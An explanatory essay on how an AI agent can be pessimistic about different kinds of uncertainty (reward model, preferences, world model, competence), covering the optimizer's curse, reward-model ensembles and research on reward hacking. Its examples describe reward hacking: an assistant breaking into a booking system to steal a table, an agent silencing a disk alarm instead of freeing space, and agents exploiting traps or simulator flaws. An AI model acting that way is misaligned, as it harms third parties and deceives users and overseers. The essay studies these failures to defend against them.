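# Which uncertainty an aligned agent should be pessimistic about

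## Four kinds of uncertainty and what pessimism does with them

An AI agent is a program that takes actions to carry out tasks, such as running commands on a server or booking a table. It is aligned to the extent that it pursues what the people it serves want. Nobody can write down everything those people want, so developers mostly estimate it. They ask people which of two outputs is better, fit a model to the answers, and train the agent to produce outputs that the model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) surveys the standard form of this procedure. The model's score is a proxy, which is a measurable objective that the agent optimizes in place of what people want.

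An agent that searches hard through its options tends to choose one whose value it overestimates. To counter this, a pessimistic agent judges each option by a low but plausible estimate of its value instead of its expected value, so an option it knows little about has to look very good before the agent takes it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) takes this principle from reinforcement learning, where it keeps an agent away from actions whose rewards the agent cannot estimate reliably.

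A pessimistic agent gives a low estimate of value when it is in doubt. It can be wrong about its learned measure of success, what people want, how the world works, and what it can do itself. Caution about one of these does little to protect against errors in another.

### Where an agent can be wrong

A reward model is a function, learned from human judgements, that scores an agent's outputs or actions. Reward-model uncertainty is doubt about whether that score matches the judgement people would give if they examined the case. Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, gives an example in the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024). A user asks an assistant for a table at a fully booked restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs-up, which they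 would not have given had they known how the assistant got it. The score is wrong even though it is clear what the user wants.

Preference uncertainty is doubt about what people want, because they disagree, have not said, or have not decided. A flawless reward model would not remove it, because the model could predict every person's considered judgement and whose judgement should count would still be an open question. Liu and colleagues also separate the two problems, asking first whose preferences a reward model represents and only later how reliably anyone can estimate them. An average over everyone, a score for one subgroup and a score for one person are different targets, and fitting a model more carefully does not settle which one to use.

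*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) assumes that designers could specify their own preferences given enough time, and are uncertain only because they have not yet done the work. This leaves out people who have no settled preferences. In that case, *Constructive Alignment* (2026) recommends keeping the person's future options open rather than committing to a guess.

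Dragan's talk explains why better knowledge of people need not resolve both of these uncertainties. Ten years ago the worry was that a robot told to clean a room would sweep away a house of cards because it didn't know the owner cared about it. A current language model can predict that the owner probably cares. But developers don't know how to turn such predictions into the training target, so they train on a reward model built from human feedback. An agent can therefore have a good idea of what people want while it optimizes a score that differs from it.

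The world model is the agent's set of beliefs about what will follow from each action. Errors in these beliefs can look like a clash of values to an observer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that a person and an AI with identical tastes may still decide differently if they hold different beliefs about the state of the world.

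Competence uncertainty is doubt about whether the agent can carry out a plan, or judge its own plans, as well as it expects. A surgeon can know exactly what an operation does for a patient and still overrate their own skill. Competence uncertainty can overlap with world-model uncertainty, since an agent that includes itself in its model of the world could represent its own limitations there. Separating the two is still useful because they depend on different evidence. An agent that inspects a disk learns about the disk, but not about whether it can run a delicate migration without a mistake.

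Measuring the four kinds separately takes some care. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes one signal for the model's own uncertainty and another for variation between human raters. The first signal is the amount of disagreement within an ensemble of models that do the same job. But these models estimate the long-run value of an action, so their disagreement may come from uncertainty about the score, uncertainty about what the action leads to, or both.

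### What more data can and cannot remove

Statisticians usually sort uncertainty by whether data can reduce it. They call uncertainty about the next spin of a fair roulette wheel aleatoric, because it remains however long one watches the wheel. Uncertainty about how a wheel is built is epistemic, and on the textbook account enough observation removes it.

The textbook account is incomplete, as *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves with a small example. Someone flips a coin and hides the result. A learner can collect any number of examples from region 0, where the labels are fresh coin flips independent of the hidden one. In region 1, every label equals the hidden result. The learner's uncertainty about a label in region 1 is exactly one bit, however many examples it collects from region 0. A single label from region 1 removes that uncertainty. So uncertainty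 can come from chance, from ignorance that more of the same data removes, or from ignorance that only data from elsewhere removes.

Uncertainty in reward models is often of this last kind. If people have rated ten thousand outputs of a familiar kind, another ten thousand such ratings will add very little information about an output unlike any of them. Having one person examine the unfamiliar output might be enough to resolve the uncertainty.

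Whether uncertainty can be removed also depends on what the agent may do. In the position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025), Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci discuss an ambiguous request, where the ambiguity is irreducible for a system that can only predict but reducible for one that can ask a follow-up question. If the person has not decided what they want, asking may only establish that. The paper also cites experiments in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. Anyone who chooses a method because it reports epistemic uncertainty separately should check that this estimate differs in practice from the aleatoric one.

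### Why errors that average zero still do harm

Unbiased errors average out if the agent picks options at random, but not if it picks the one that looks best.

Suppose an agent scores N options that are all truly worth the same, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation one. The agent takes the option with the highest estimate, which is the one with the largest error because the true values are equal. This error averages 1.54 for 10 options and 2.51 for 100, by the exact values in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. For 1,000 options it averages about 3.24, by the approximation (0.2069 ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴ from Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. The chosen option's estimate is therefore biased upward, even though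 each estimate was unbiased before the choice. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and stressed that the disappointment comes from the selection, even when the estimates themselves are unbiased.

With errors as well behaved as these, the optimizer's curse is less severe than its name suggests. The selected error grows very slowly with the number of options, reaching only about 6.4 with ten billion. Real options also differ in true value, which reduces the expected disappointment. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, recomputed a case with three options after finding a mistake in their simulation. When all three are equally good, the expected disappointment is 0.85. It falls to 0.54 when the true values lie one standard deviation apart and to 0.07 when they lie three apart, where the decision maker picks the best option 98%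 of the time.

The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes the estimate over-optimistic, but the decision itself may be perfectly good. Suppose the true values of 100 options and the errors in estimating them have the same standard deviation. The highest estimate then averages about 3.5 of these standard deviations above the mean, and half of that excess is error. The agent should still choose the option with the highest estimate, but expect it to turn out worse than estimated.

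That reassurance depends on every estimate being about equally noisy. Suppose true values have mean zero and variance 4. One option has an estimate of 3 with error variance 12, and another has an estimate of 2 with error variance 4. The Bayesian correction that Smith and Winkler recommend shrinks each estimate towards the mean by the factor 4/(4 + error variance), so noisier estimates shrink more. The 3 becomes 0.75 and the 2 becomes 1, so the second option is the better choice despite its lower raw estimate. An optimizer that goes by raw estimates will make this mistake systematically, because the noisiest options are overrepresented among the highest estimates.

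Learned scores have this kind of uneven noise. Liu and colleagues observe that the important error is the reward model's error on the output the optimizer selects, and that good average accuracy on past comparisons does not bound it. Optimization also moves the agent towards outputs that were rare or absent when people gave their judgements. Yu and colleagues measured the consequence with best-of-N, in which a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% by N = 512. Independent normal errors of equal size could not have caused that fall, because more candidates would then have meant better picks on average. Yu and colleagues attribute the fall to unusual answers that get high scores through accidental correlations.

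This isn't specific to reward models. If an agent computes a plan's value from a learned score, a guess about what people want, a forecast and an assessment of its own skill, the top-ranked plan will tend to look better than it is because of errors in whichever of these the agent estimates worst.

### Three ways to choose

Let V(a, h) be the value of option a if hypothesis h is true. A hypothesis may concern any of the four things an agent can be wrong about.

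An expected-value agent averages V(a, h) over the hypotheses, weighting each by its probability, and takes the option with the highest average. If the probabilities are sound, this already accounts for all the agent's uncertainty, and there is no obvious reason to do anything else. The case for pessimism is that the probabilities may be unsound, or that the agent may have implicitly given probability one to "my reward model is right".

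A lower confidence bound is an estimate minus a penalty that grows with the uncertainty of the estimate. Yu and colleagues write it for a reward model as r̂ − λα, where r̂ is the learned score of an output, α measures how uncertain that score is, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ = 0, the agent trusts the score as it is. A lower bound is more severe than Smith and Winkler's shrinkage because it is meant to fall below the true value most of the time, while shrinkage is meant to be right on average.

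Under the worst-case or maximin rule, the agent finds the lowest value of each option over a set of hypotheses and takes the option whose lowest value is highest. The rule needs no probabilities, which is useful when nobody has any, but its results depend heavily on which hypotheses are in the set. If the set is too wide, every option ends in disaster under some hypothesis, and the rule can no longer distinguish between options. Marklund and colleagues object to measuring harm against the worst case for a related reason. The worst case is what a knowledgeable and malicious agent would bring about, whereas the usual worry is an agent that does damage as a by-product of some other goal. They instead measure harm relative to the value people would have had with no agent.

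If the set is too narrow, the agent isn't protected from whatever was left out. Dragan recommends keeping a distribution over possible reward functions because it guards against accidental correlations, such as when the answers users liked happened to contain emojis. But Dragan adds that this doesn't help when the feedback is systematically biased. If every user who got the stolen table gave a thumbs-up, every reward function that fits the data gives high reward to stealing tables.

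It also matters whose hypotheses these are. Researchers commonly treat the prior, the starting distribution over hypotheses, as the agent's own beliefs. Marklund and colleagues object that the designer chose the agent's prior, so it is part of what is being evaluated. The same objection applies to pessimism. An agent's safety in the worst case *it can conceive of* is a fact about the agent, and someone judging the method needs to consider what they themselves can conceive of.

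Pessimism of this sort is a form of ambiguity aversion, which is easy to confuse with risk aversion. Suppose a roulette wheel lands on red exactly half the time, and a bet pays $100 if the player names the right colour. Someone who knows these odds but would rather have a sure $40 is risk averse, because they dislike the spread of payoffs. Now suppose the share of red on a second wheel could be anything from none to all. (*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) uses wheels of unknown construction to illustrate epistemic uncertainty.) Someone happy to bet on either colour at the first wheel but on neither at the second is ambiguity averse, because they dislike not knowing the odds. A maximin agent values the bet at $50 on the first wheel and $0 on the second, whichever colour it names, because it takes a plain average within each hypothesis and is pessimistic only about which hypothesis holds.

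The confusion matters because "mean minus λ times spread" can express either attitude. The formula describes risk aversion when the spread is across outcomes under one trusted model, and ambiguity aversion when it is across rival models. Risk aversion does not protect an agent from faults in a reward model it trusts. It may even lead the agent to exploit them, since that is often the most reliable way to get a high score.

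Some conservative methods don't estimate uncertainty for each option. A quantilizer, for example, picks at random from the top fraction of actions drawn from a trusted distribution, and an impact penalty lowers the score of actions that change the world relative to a baseline.

### An invented example: the disk-space alarm

This example and its numbers are invented. An alarm on a company's server reports that the disk is nearly full, and an agent has five options for clearing it. The first column of numbers gives the score the agent expects from each option if its reward model, its idea of people's preferences, its world model and its view of its own competence are all sound. Each of the other columns gives the option's value if only one of these is unsound.

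| Option | Expected score | Reward model bad | Preferences bad | World model bad | Competence bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the alarm threshold | 11 | −5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Delete old backups | 10 | 9 | −20 | 9 | 9 |
| Compress the database | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | −20 |
| Move files to a second disk | 8 | 7 | 7 | −20 | 7 |
| Ask and wait | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each of the first four options has one weakness. Raising the threshold silences the alarm but frees no space, so it is worth doing only if the learned score, which depends on the alarm alone, is correct. Deleting old backups frees plenty of space, but would be a disaster if the company wanted to keep them. Compressing the database works if the agent does it correctly, but a mistake would corrupt the data. Moving files to the second disk is simple, but another program may wipe that disk every night. The fifth option, asking a person,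 is safe but slow.

An agent that maximizes expected score raises the threshold, which has an expected score of 11. An agent that is pessimistic about one kind of uncertainty judges each option by its score in the corresponding bad column. If it is pessimistic about preferences alone, the threshold trick scores 10 and the next best option, compression, scores 8. If it is pessimistic about the world alone or competence alone, the trick scores 10 and deleting the backups scores 9. The agent still raises the threshold in all three cases. Only pessimism about the reward model changes its choice, because the trick then scores −5 and the agent deletes the backups, which scores 9.

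An agent that is pessimistic about several things at once assigns each action its lowest value across the columns for those things. If it is pessimistic about the reward model and preferences, the trick is worth −5 and deletion −20, so it compresses the database, which is worth 8. If it is also pessimistic about competence, compression falls to −20, so it moves the files, which is worth 7. If it is pessimistic about all four, moving the files also falls to −20, so it asks, which is worth 1.

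The four pessimisms can be switched on or off in sixteen combinations. The agent raises the threshold in exactly the eight that leave out pessimism about the reward model. These include the case where it is pessimistic about preferences, world and competence together, and so would appear very cautious.

The other two rules treat the same table differently. Suppose the agent puts a probability p on its reward model being bad and trusts everything else. The trick then scores 11 − 16p on average and deleting the backups scores 10 − p, so deletion scores higher when p exceeds 1/15, or about 7%. The agent needs only an honest probability to make this choice, not pessimism. A lower confidence bound that deducts λ times the gap between the expected score and the bad column gives the same formulas with λ in place of p, and at λ = 1 it becomes the worst case.

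Applying the penalty to all four uncertainties works less well. Suppose the agent deducts λ times the gap between an option's expected score and the lowest value in its row. At λ = 0.5, the trick is worth 3, asking is worth 1, and the other options are below zero, so the agent raises the threshold. It keeps doing so until λ passes 0.625, then switches directly to asking, without ever choosing deletion, compression or the move. Moderate caution about everything favours the trick because its bad case happens to be the mildest of the four.

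Asking is sometimes clearly right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that proposes to reroute network traffic without knowing whether the operator would approve, and recommends that the model explain the trade-off and request confirmation. In the disk example, asking is the best option only because every alternative leaves one question open, and some of those questions are easy to answer. If the agent inspects the second disk and finds it sound, it no longer has reason to be pessimistic about the world on that point. It can then move the files, with a worst case of 7, while staying as pessimistic as before about everything else.

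## How to find out which uncertainty a decision depends on

In the disk-space example, inspecting the second disk was worth the trouble because the agent's choice depended on what it found. But much of an agent's uncertainty makes no difference to what it should do. Being cautious about that uncertainty wastes effort, even when the agent is very unsure.

### A procedure

We can start with the agent's best guess about each of the four things it can be wrong about, and work out which option scores highest. We then replace one guess with other plausible versions, keep the other three fixed, and work out the highest-scoring option again. For the reward model, this means rescoring the options with other reward models that fit the same data. For preferences, it means scoring them for different people, or under different answers to an unsettled question. For the world model, it means recomputing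 the consequences, and for competence, it means assuming a lower chance that the agent carries out the plan correctly.

If the same option is best every time, that uncertainty alone doesn't affect the decision. If the best option changes, the agent should look for evidence that would reduce the uncertainty, or be pessimistic about it if that evidence is too hard to get.

| Uncertainty | Evidence that shrinks it | How to measure it |
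|---|---|---|
| Reward model | More comparisons, of outputs like the one in question | Disagreement among reward models |
| Preferences | Asking the people concerned | Disagreement among annotators |
| World model | Observation, or a small reversible experiment | Disagreement among dynamics models |
| Competence | Trial runs where failure is cheap | Predicted against actual success |

The check has to be repeated whenever the top-ranked plan changes. In the disk-space example, only doubt about the reward model displaces the threshold trick from first place. Deleting the backups then ranks first, and uncertainty about preferences starts to matter. Checking one uncertainty at a time can also miss doubts that matter only in combination. For example, a plan with a fallback may still work if the world model is wrong or if the agent makes mistakes carrying it out, but not if both happen. Four uncertainties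 make only six pairs, so checking every pair is worthwhile when the stakes are high.

### Measuring each kind

Reward models trained on the same data with the same settings can still score the same answer differently. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten models this way, and their scores for one answer about who created Superman varied widely. The standard deviation of such scores is the usual measure of uncertainty.

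Some of that spread can be meaningless because, as Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons identify only differences in reward. Two reward models can agree on every comparison while one scores everything five points higher. For this reason, *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for testing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, adds a training term that pulls scores towards zero. When choosing between two options, it is safer to measure how much the models disagree about the *difference* between the options' scores.

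*RewardUQ* also tests whether its uncertainty estimates are reliable. It puts an interval around each score and counts how often two scores are ranked wrongly even though their intervals do not overlap. A pessimistic agent will not catch these confident mistakes. None of the four methods compared was best in every case. The starting model mattered more than the method, and models already tuned for scoring rewards generally did better.

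Disagreement among annotators, the people who compare or rate outputs, is harder to interpret. Suppose half the labels favour answer A and half favour B. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish three explanations, each of which calls for a different response. If every annotator is answering at random, a developer should average out the noise. If half firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B, the developer should personalize. If nobody has a preference and the form made them pick, the developer should ask further questions.

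Two changes to the questionnaire separate these cases. One is to ask the same person the same question twice. The lasting disagreement between people is twice the difference between the chance that two different annotators disagree and the chance that one annotator contradicts themselves. If those chances are 50% and 10%, the lasting disagreement is 0.8, on a scale where 1 means two firmly opposed camps of equal size. The other is to allow "no preference" as an answer. Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on synthetic data, and real annotators who remember their first answer would look more consistent than they are.

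When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed highly inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They also warn that consistency checks miss people who understand the question differently. If one annotator reads "helpful" as informative and another reads it as emotionally supportive, each can be consistent, and their disagreement will look like a difference in preferences even though the wording caused it.

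Developers can look for uncertainty in the world model by training several dynamics models, which predict the next state from the current state and an action, and comparing their predictions. The models tend to disagree where the training data is sparse. They won't disagree about something the data leaves out altogether, such as a nightly wipe that never appears in daytime logs.

An agent needs trials to find out how competent it is. If it gives itself a 90% chance of success on each of 50 test migrations and completes 35, its observed success rate is 70%. The standard error is about 6 percentage points, so the 20-point gap is unlikely to be bad luck.

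### Splitting the variance

The law of total variance divides uncertainty about an option's value Y between chance and disagreement among models M:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | M)] + Var(E[Y | M])

The first term is the average variance within a model, and the second is the variance of the models' average predictions. If the models differ in more than one respect, the second term can be divided further.

Suppose an agent can speed up a website by adding a cache, which stores pages that visitors have already requested, or by rewriting a slow database query. Reward model A gives a lot of credit for speed and reward model B gives little, and the agent doesn't know which is right. It also doesn't know whether visitors keep requesting the same pages, which is when a cache helps. The four combinations are equally likely.

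| | Visitors repeat requests | Visitors rarely repeat requests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | cache 12, query 9 | cache 8, query 9 |
| Reward model B | cache 4, query 1 | cache 0, query 1 |

The cache is worth 6 on average, with a variance of 20 across the four cells. Switching the reward model changes the cache's average value from 10 to 2, which accounts for 16 of the 20. Switching the world model changes it from 8 to 4, which accounts for the other 4. If chance events add a variance of 5 within each cell, the total variance is 25, of which 64% comes from the reward model, 16% from the world model and 20% from chance.

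The agent should read the request log rather than collect more human ratings, because its choice depends only on whether visitors repeat their requests. Under either reward model, the cache wins by 3 if they do and loses by 1 if they don't. The variance of the *difference* between the options is 4, and all of it comes from the world model. An agent that is pessimistic only about the reward model still picks the cache, which it values at 2 against 1 for the query. An agent that is pessimistic only about the world model picks the query, which it values at 5 against 4 for the cache.

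The split between chance and disagreement also depends on the formula. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) uses an ensemble of models that each predict a full distribution of returns, and measures disagreement at each quantile. Suppose one model predicts 0 or 10 with equal probability and another predicts 4 or 6 with equal probability. Both average 5, so the formula above attributes all of the variance, 13, to chance. Measuring disagreement at each quantile compares 0 with 4 and 10 with 6, which attributes 4 of the variance to disagreement and 9 to chance.

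For predictions of which answer a person will prefer, the same idea works with entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. *AERO* (2026), a method for deciding when to ask for human feedback, subtracts the ambiguity that remains under a fixed model from the total uncertainty, leaving the disagreement between models. If two models both predict 50–50, the total is one bit, all of it ambiguity. The total is also one bit when the models are certain of opposite answers, but then all of it is disagreement.

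The data alone do not explain the high correlations mentioned earlier between estimates of chance and estimates of ignorance. For ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) estimated that the images could account for a rank correlation of at most 0.45. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof and colleagues) describes results in which the estimate of chance detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as the estimate of ignorance, even though only the estimate of ignorance is meant to detect them.

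### A test case: Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting

Disha Singha's *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* uses its two signals, model disagreement and annotator disagreement, to discount an action's score. Five value estimators supply a mean μ and a standard deviation σₘ for each action, and the ratings of three annotators supply a standard deviation σₕ. The agent takes the action with the highest

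J = μ / (1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ))

In the experiments λ is 2 and both weights are 0.5, so the divisor is 1 + σₘ + σₕ. An action worth 4 scores 2 if the disagreements σₘ and σₕ are both 0.5.

Most of the tests use grid worlds with 6, 8 or 10 squares on a side. The agent loses 0.1 points per step and gains 10 for reaching the goal. It also gains 4 each time it visits a trap square, although the true objective penalizes those visits. In the largest grid, DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, made about 4,290 trap visits in the last 100 episodes, while Singha's agent made 274, which is the 93.6% reduction reported in the paper's abstract. Three more conservative algorithms did no better than DQN. The paper lists nine baselines, but the comparison behind this figure includes only those four.

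Singha also ran tests on simulated walking robots. In one environment, the baselines reached returns of around 350, apparently by exploiting flaws in the simulator's physics. The new method stayed near 110, the level of a reference policy trained to walk smoothly.

An ablation, which removes parts of the method to see what each contributes, supports acting on uncertainty rather than only measuring it. The ordinary agent made 16.2 trap visits, and measuring both disagreements without discounting for them only lowered that to 13.5. Discounting for annotator disagreement alone lowered it to 9, discounting for value disagreement alone to 4, and discounting for both to roughly zero.

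These results are weaker evidence than they look, mainly because the annotators are simulated. According to the paper's appendix, each annotator reports the true reward plus random noise. The third annotator's noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 on ordinary squares and 1.0 on traps, so the simulation is designed to make annotators disagree more on traps. Real annotators might all misjudge a trap in the same way.

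An agent can also avoid traps without completing the task. In the smallest grid, Singha's agent ended with a true return of −4.0, which is what an agent would get from 40 steps at −0.1 each if it never reached the goal. Reaching the goal without touching a trap would have earned at least 6.

The ensemble also doesn't isolate doubt about the reward. Its members estimate long-run value, so an action with a perfectly clear reward but unpredictable consequences is penalized too. The members may also disagree simply because the agent has rarely tried an action. Finding out which uncertainty causes the penalty would require separate ensembles of reward models and dynamics models, crossed as in the cache example.

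Division causes a separate problem when values are negative. If the two disagreements add up to 4, an action worth −10 scores −2, so the agent prefers it to an action that is certain to be worth −3. Singha's proof that uncertainty lowers the score covers only positive values. A reward model learned from comparisons has an arbitrary zero point, so it is also arbitrary which actions the formula penalizes for uncertainty and which it favours. Subtracting a penalty avoids this problem.

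The whole method depends on the assumption that the expected gap between the proxy reward and the true reward is at most f(σₘ, σₕ), where f increases with both disagreements. This is easy to satisfy, because f could be enormous even when both disagreements are zero. The assumption is useful only if f is small when both disagreements are small, that is, if agreement implies accuracy. The grid worlds cannot test that, because the annotators were built to disagree at the traps. The stolen restaurant table from Dragan's talk is a counterexample. Every user gives a thumbs-up, so σₕ is zero. With enough practice at stealing tables, the value estimators also converge, and the agent applies almost no discount.

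### When every model agrees and is wrong

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why disagreement misses such cases. They consider J judges, which may be reward models or language models that score outputs. Each judge's error is a part c that all of them share plus an independent part u of its own. Then

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) · Var(u)

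Disagreement among judges does not measure the error they share. If five judges have no shared error c and their individual errors have Var(u) = 5, their disagreement is 4 and the variance of their average error is 1. If instead Var(c) = 4 and Var(u) = 1, the disagreement falls to 0.8 but the variance of the average error rises to 4.2. The second panel would look more reliable because it disagrees a fifth as much, even though its error variance is about four times as large.

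An error that all the judges share cannot be detected from the panel's scores alone, however they are analyzed. If an answer's true quality were higher by some amount and every judge's error lower by the same amount, the scores would be identical. Detecting a shared error requires evidence from outside the panel or an assumption about how the errors arise.

Shared errors are common. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared ten language-model judges against trusted labels and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. Ten such judges provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, by the formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation. Three frontier models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so together they provided about as much evidence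 as 1.4 independent judges. Agreement between more accurate judges can therefore be less informative about the mistakes that remain.

Some of these mistakes come from shared habits. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four models agreed on the wrong answer to 6 of 198 hard science questions. On one of them, all four gave an energy per mole, while the reference answer gave the same energy per gram.

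Anyone who relies on a panel's disagreement should first check it against trusted judgements of similar cases. Afrin and Shihab note that an error in the trusted judgements looks the same as an error the whole panel shares, and propose using two independent checks to tell them apart. Good checks are scarce for open-ended questions. Two outside judges they tried had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

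Outside evidence can still mislead if it mixes several uncertainties. Suppose a user gives a restaurant booking a thumbs-down. The agent may have typed the wrong date, the website may have shown a table that was already gone, or the user may have wanted a quieter place. A reward model trained on the rating alone could learn to penalize that restaurant in all three cases.

The remedy is to record the steps separately. If the agent did something other than what it meant to do, that is evidence about its competence. If the action it actually took had different consequences from those it predicted for that action, that is evidence about its world model. If the learned score differs from the user's judgement once the user knows how the agent got the table, that is evidence about the reward model. If users who know all the facts still disagree with one another, or with themselves a month later,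 the uncertainty is about preferences. Twenty practice bookings might help the agent that typed the wrong date, but another thousand restaurant ratings would not.

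## Pessimism about the reward model: ensembles and lower confidence bounds

When a decision depends on the reward model and nobody can examine enough cases to resolve doubts about its scores, the agent can lower the scores it has reason to distrust. Most methods for doing this train an ensemble of reward models and combine their scores. They differ mainly in how much weight they give to the lowest scores.

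### How a policy finds the errors

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its outputs. For a language model, it is the probability of each possible answer to a prompt. In each round of training with a reward model, the language model writes some answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model slightly overrates long answers, the next round will contain more of them, including some longer than any that annotators compared. The reward model's scores for those answers are extrapolations, and training reinforces the answers whose scores are too high. This can happen even if the language model has no knowledge of the reward model's flaws.

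Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton documented the effect in 2023. They used a stronger "gold" reward model to stand in for human judgement, and found that its scores diverged from those of the reward model used in training as training went on (recounted in Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026, *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*).

Accuracy tests can miss disagreement between reward models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, using five pretraining runs and five fine-tuning runs from each. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs were used to select the best of 16 answers, they selected different ones more than half the time. Their disagreement grew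 during reinforcement learning. The human comparisons had not determined how to score the answers that optimization favours, so the models scored them differently.

### Mean, minimum and variance

If reward models err in different ways, an answer that one model overrates may get lower scores from the others. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) proposed three ways to combine the scores. The mean rule averages them. The minimum rule takes the lowest, which is the worst-case rule applied to the ensemble. The variance rule subtracts λ times the variance of the scores from their average.

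The mean rule isn't pessimistic. If four reward models score an answer 0 and a fifth wrongly scores it 10, the mean is 2, so the fifth model's mistake still raises the policy's reward. Taking the minimum gives 0, and this protects the agent as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the answer.

Both the minimum and the variance require the reward models to share a scale, and training on comparisons alone doesn't ensure this. If one model scores every answer five points lower than the others do, it will supply the minimum nearly every time, and the ensemble will in effect be a single model.

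The variance rule also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so the developer has to halve λ to keep the same ranking.

### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami and colleagues start from a probability distribution p over the score r that an answer deserves. With an ensemble of K models, each model's score gets probability 1/K. They then imagine an adversary who may replace p with any other distribution Q, but who pays β times the KL divergence from p to Q, a measure of how far Q departs from p. The answer's pessimistic value is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

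min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }

The minimizing distribution is

Q*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β) / C, where C = E_p[exp(−r/β)]

So the adversary multiplies the probability of each score by a factor that grows as the score falls, and C makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives log(Q*/p) = −r/β − log C. The adversary's payment is β times the average of this under Q*, which is −E_Q*[r] − β log C. Adding the expected score E_Q*[r] cancels the first term and leaves

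pessimistic value = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

In finance this is the entropic risk measure. All three ensemble rules come out of it.

When β is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary close to p, and the value approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the penalty becomes negligible, so the adversary puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score and the value approaches the minimum. If m of the K models give the lowest score, the value for small β is about that score plus β log(K/m).

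For the variance rule, Hahami and colleagues expand the formula as a series:

μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …

Here μ is the mean, σ² is the variance, and κ₃ is the third central moment, which is negative when the scores have a long lower tail. Dropping the terms after the variance gives the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). If p is normal, those terms are zero, so μ − σ²/(2β) is exact.

Standard training already has a number β, which sets the strength of the KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Hahami and colleagues also use β to set the amount of pessimism, instead of choosing λ separately. But they say that the two coefficients play distinct roles and need not be equal, so the derivation gives a convenient default without determining the right amount of pessimism.

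Flipping the signs gives β log E_p[exp(r/β)], which makes an agent optimistic. Hahami and colleagues reach this version by treating exp(r/β) as the probability that an answer counts as optimal and averaging over the possible values of r. The exponential grows so steeply that high scores dominate the average. If r is normally distributed, the result is μ + σ²/(2β), so uncertainty raises an answer's value and the agent favours answers on which its reward models disagree. An agent that maximizes expected score minus the usual KL penalty would use the mean. The designer therefore has to decide whether uncertainty should count for or against an answer.

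### A worked example

In an invented example, ten reward models score two answers. Eight score the disputed answer 2, and the other two score it −2. All ten score the rival answer 0.5, so every rule values it at 0.5.

| Rule | Value of the disputed answer |
|---|---|
| Mean | 1.2 |
| Minimum | −2 |
| Exact formula, β = 1 | −0.46 |
| Variance rule, β = 1 | −0.08 |
| Exact formula, β = 0.25 | −1.60 |
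| Variance rule, β = 0.25 | −3.92 |
| Optimistic formula, β = 1 | 1.78 |

At β = 1, the exact formula gives −log(0.8e⁻² + 0.2e²), or about −0.46. The adversary raises the weight of the two dissenting models from 20% to 93%, which lowers the expected score to −1.73. Adding the penalty of 1.27 for changing the weights gives −0.46.

The variance of the ten scores is 2.56, so the variance rule gives 1.2 − 1.28 = −0.08. The penalty is smaller than the exact formula's here because the variance rule uses only the size of the spread and ignores the long lower tail. At β = 2, this difference changes the decision. The exact formula values the disputed answer at 0.35, so the agent picks the rival, while the variance rule values it at 0.56, so the agent picks the disputed answer.

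At β = 0.25 the variance rule errs in the other direction. Its value of −3.92 is lower than any model's score, so no reweighting of the ten models could produce it. An agent using the rule would prefer an answer that all ten models score −3, even though every model scores the disputed answer higher. In this example the rule's value is below the lowest model score whenever β is under 0.4.

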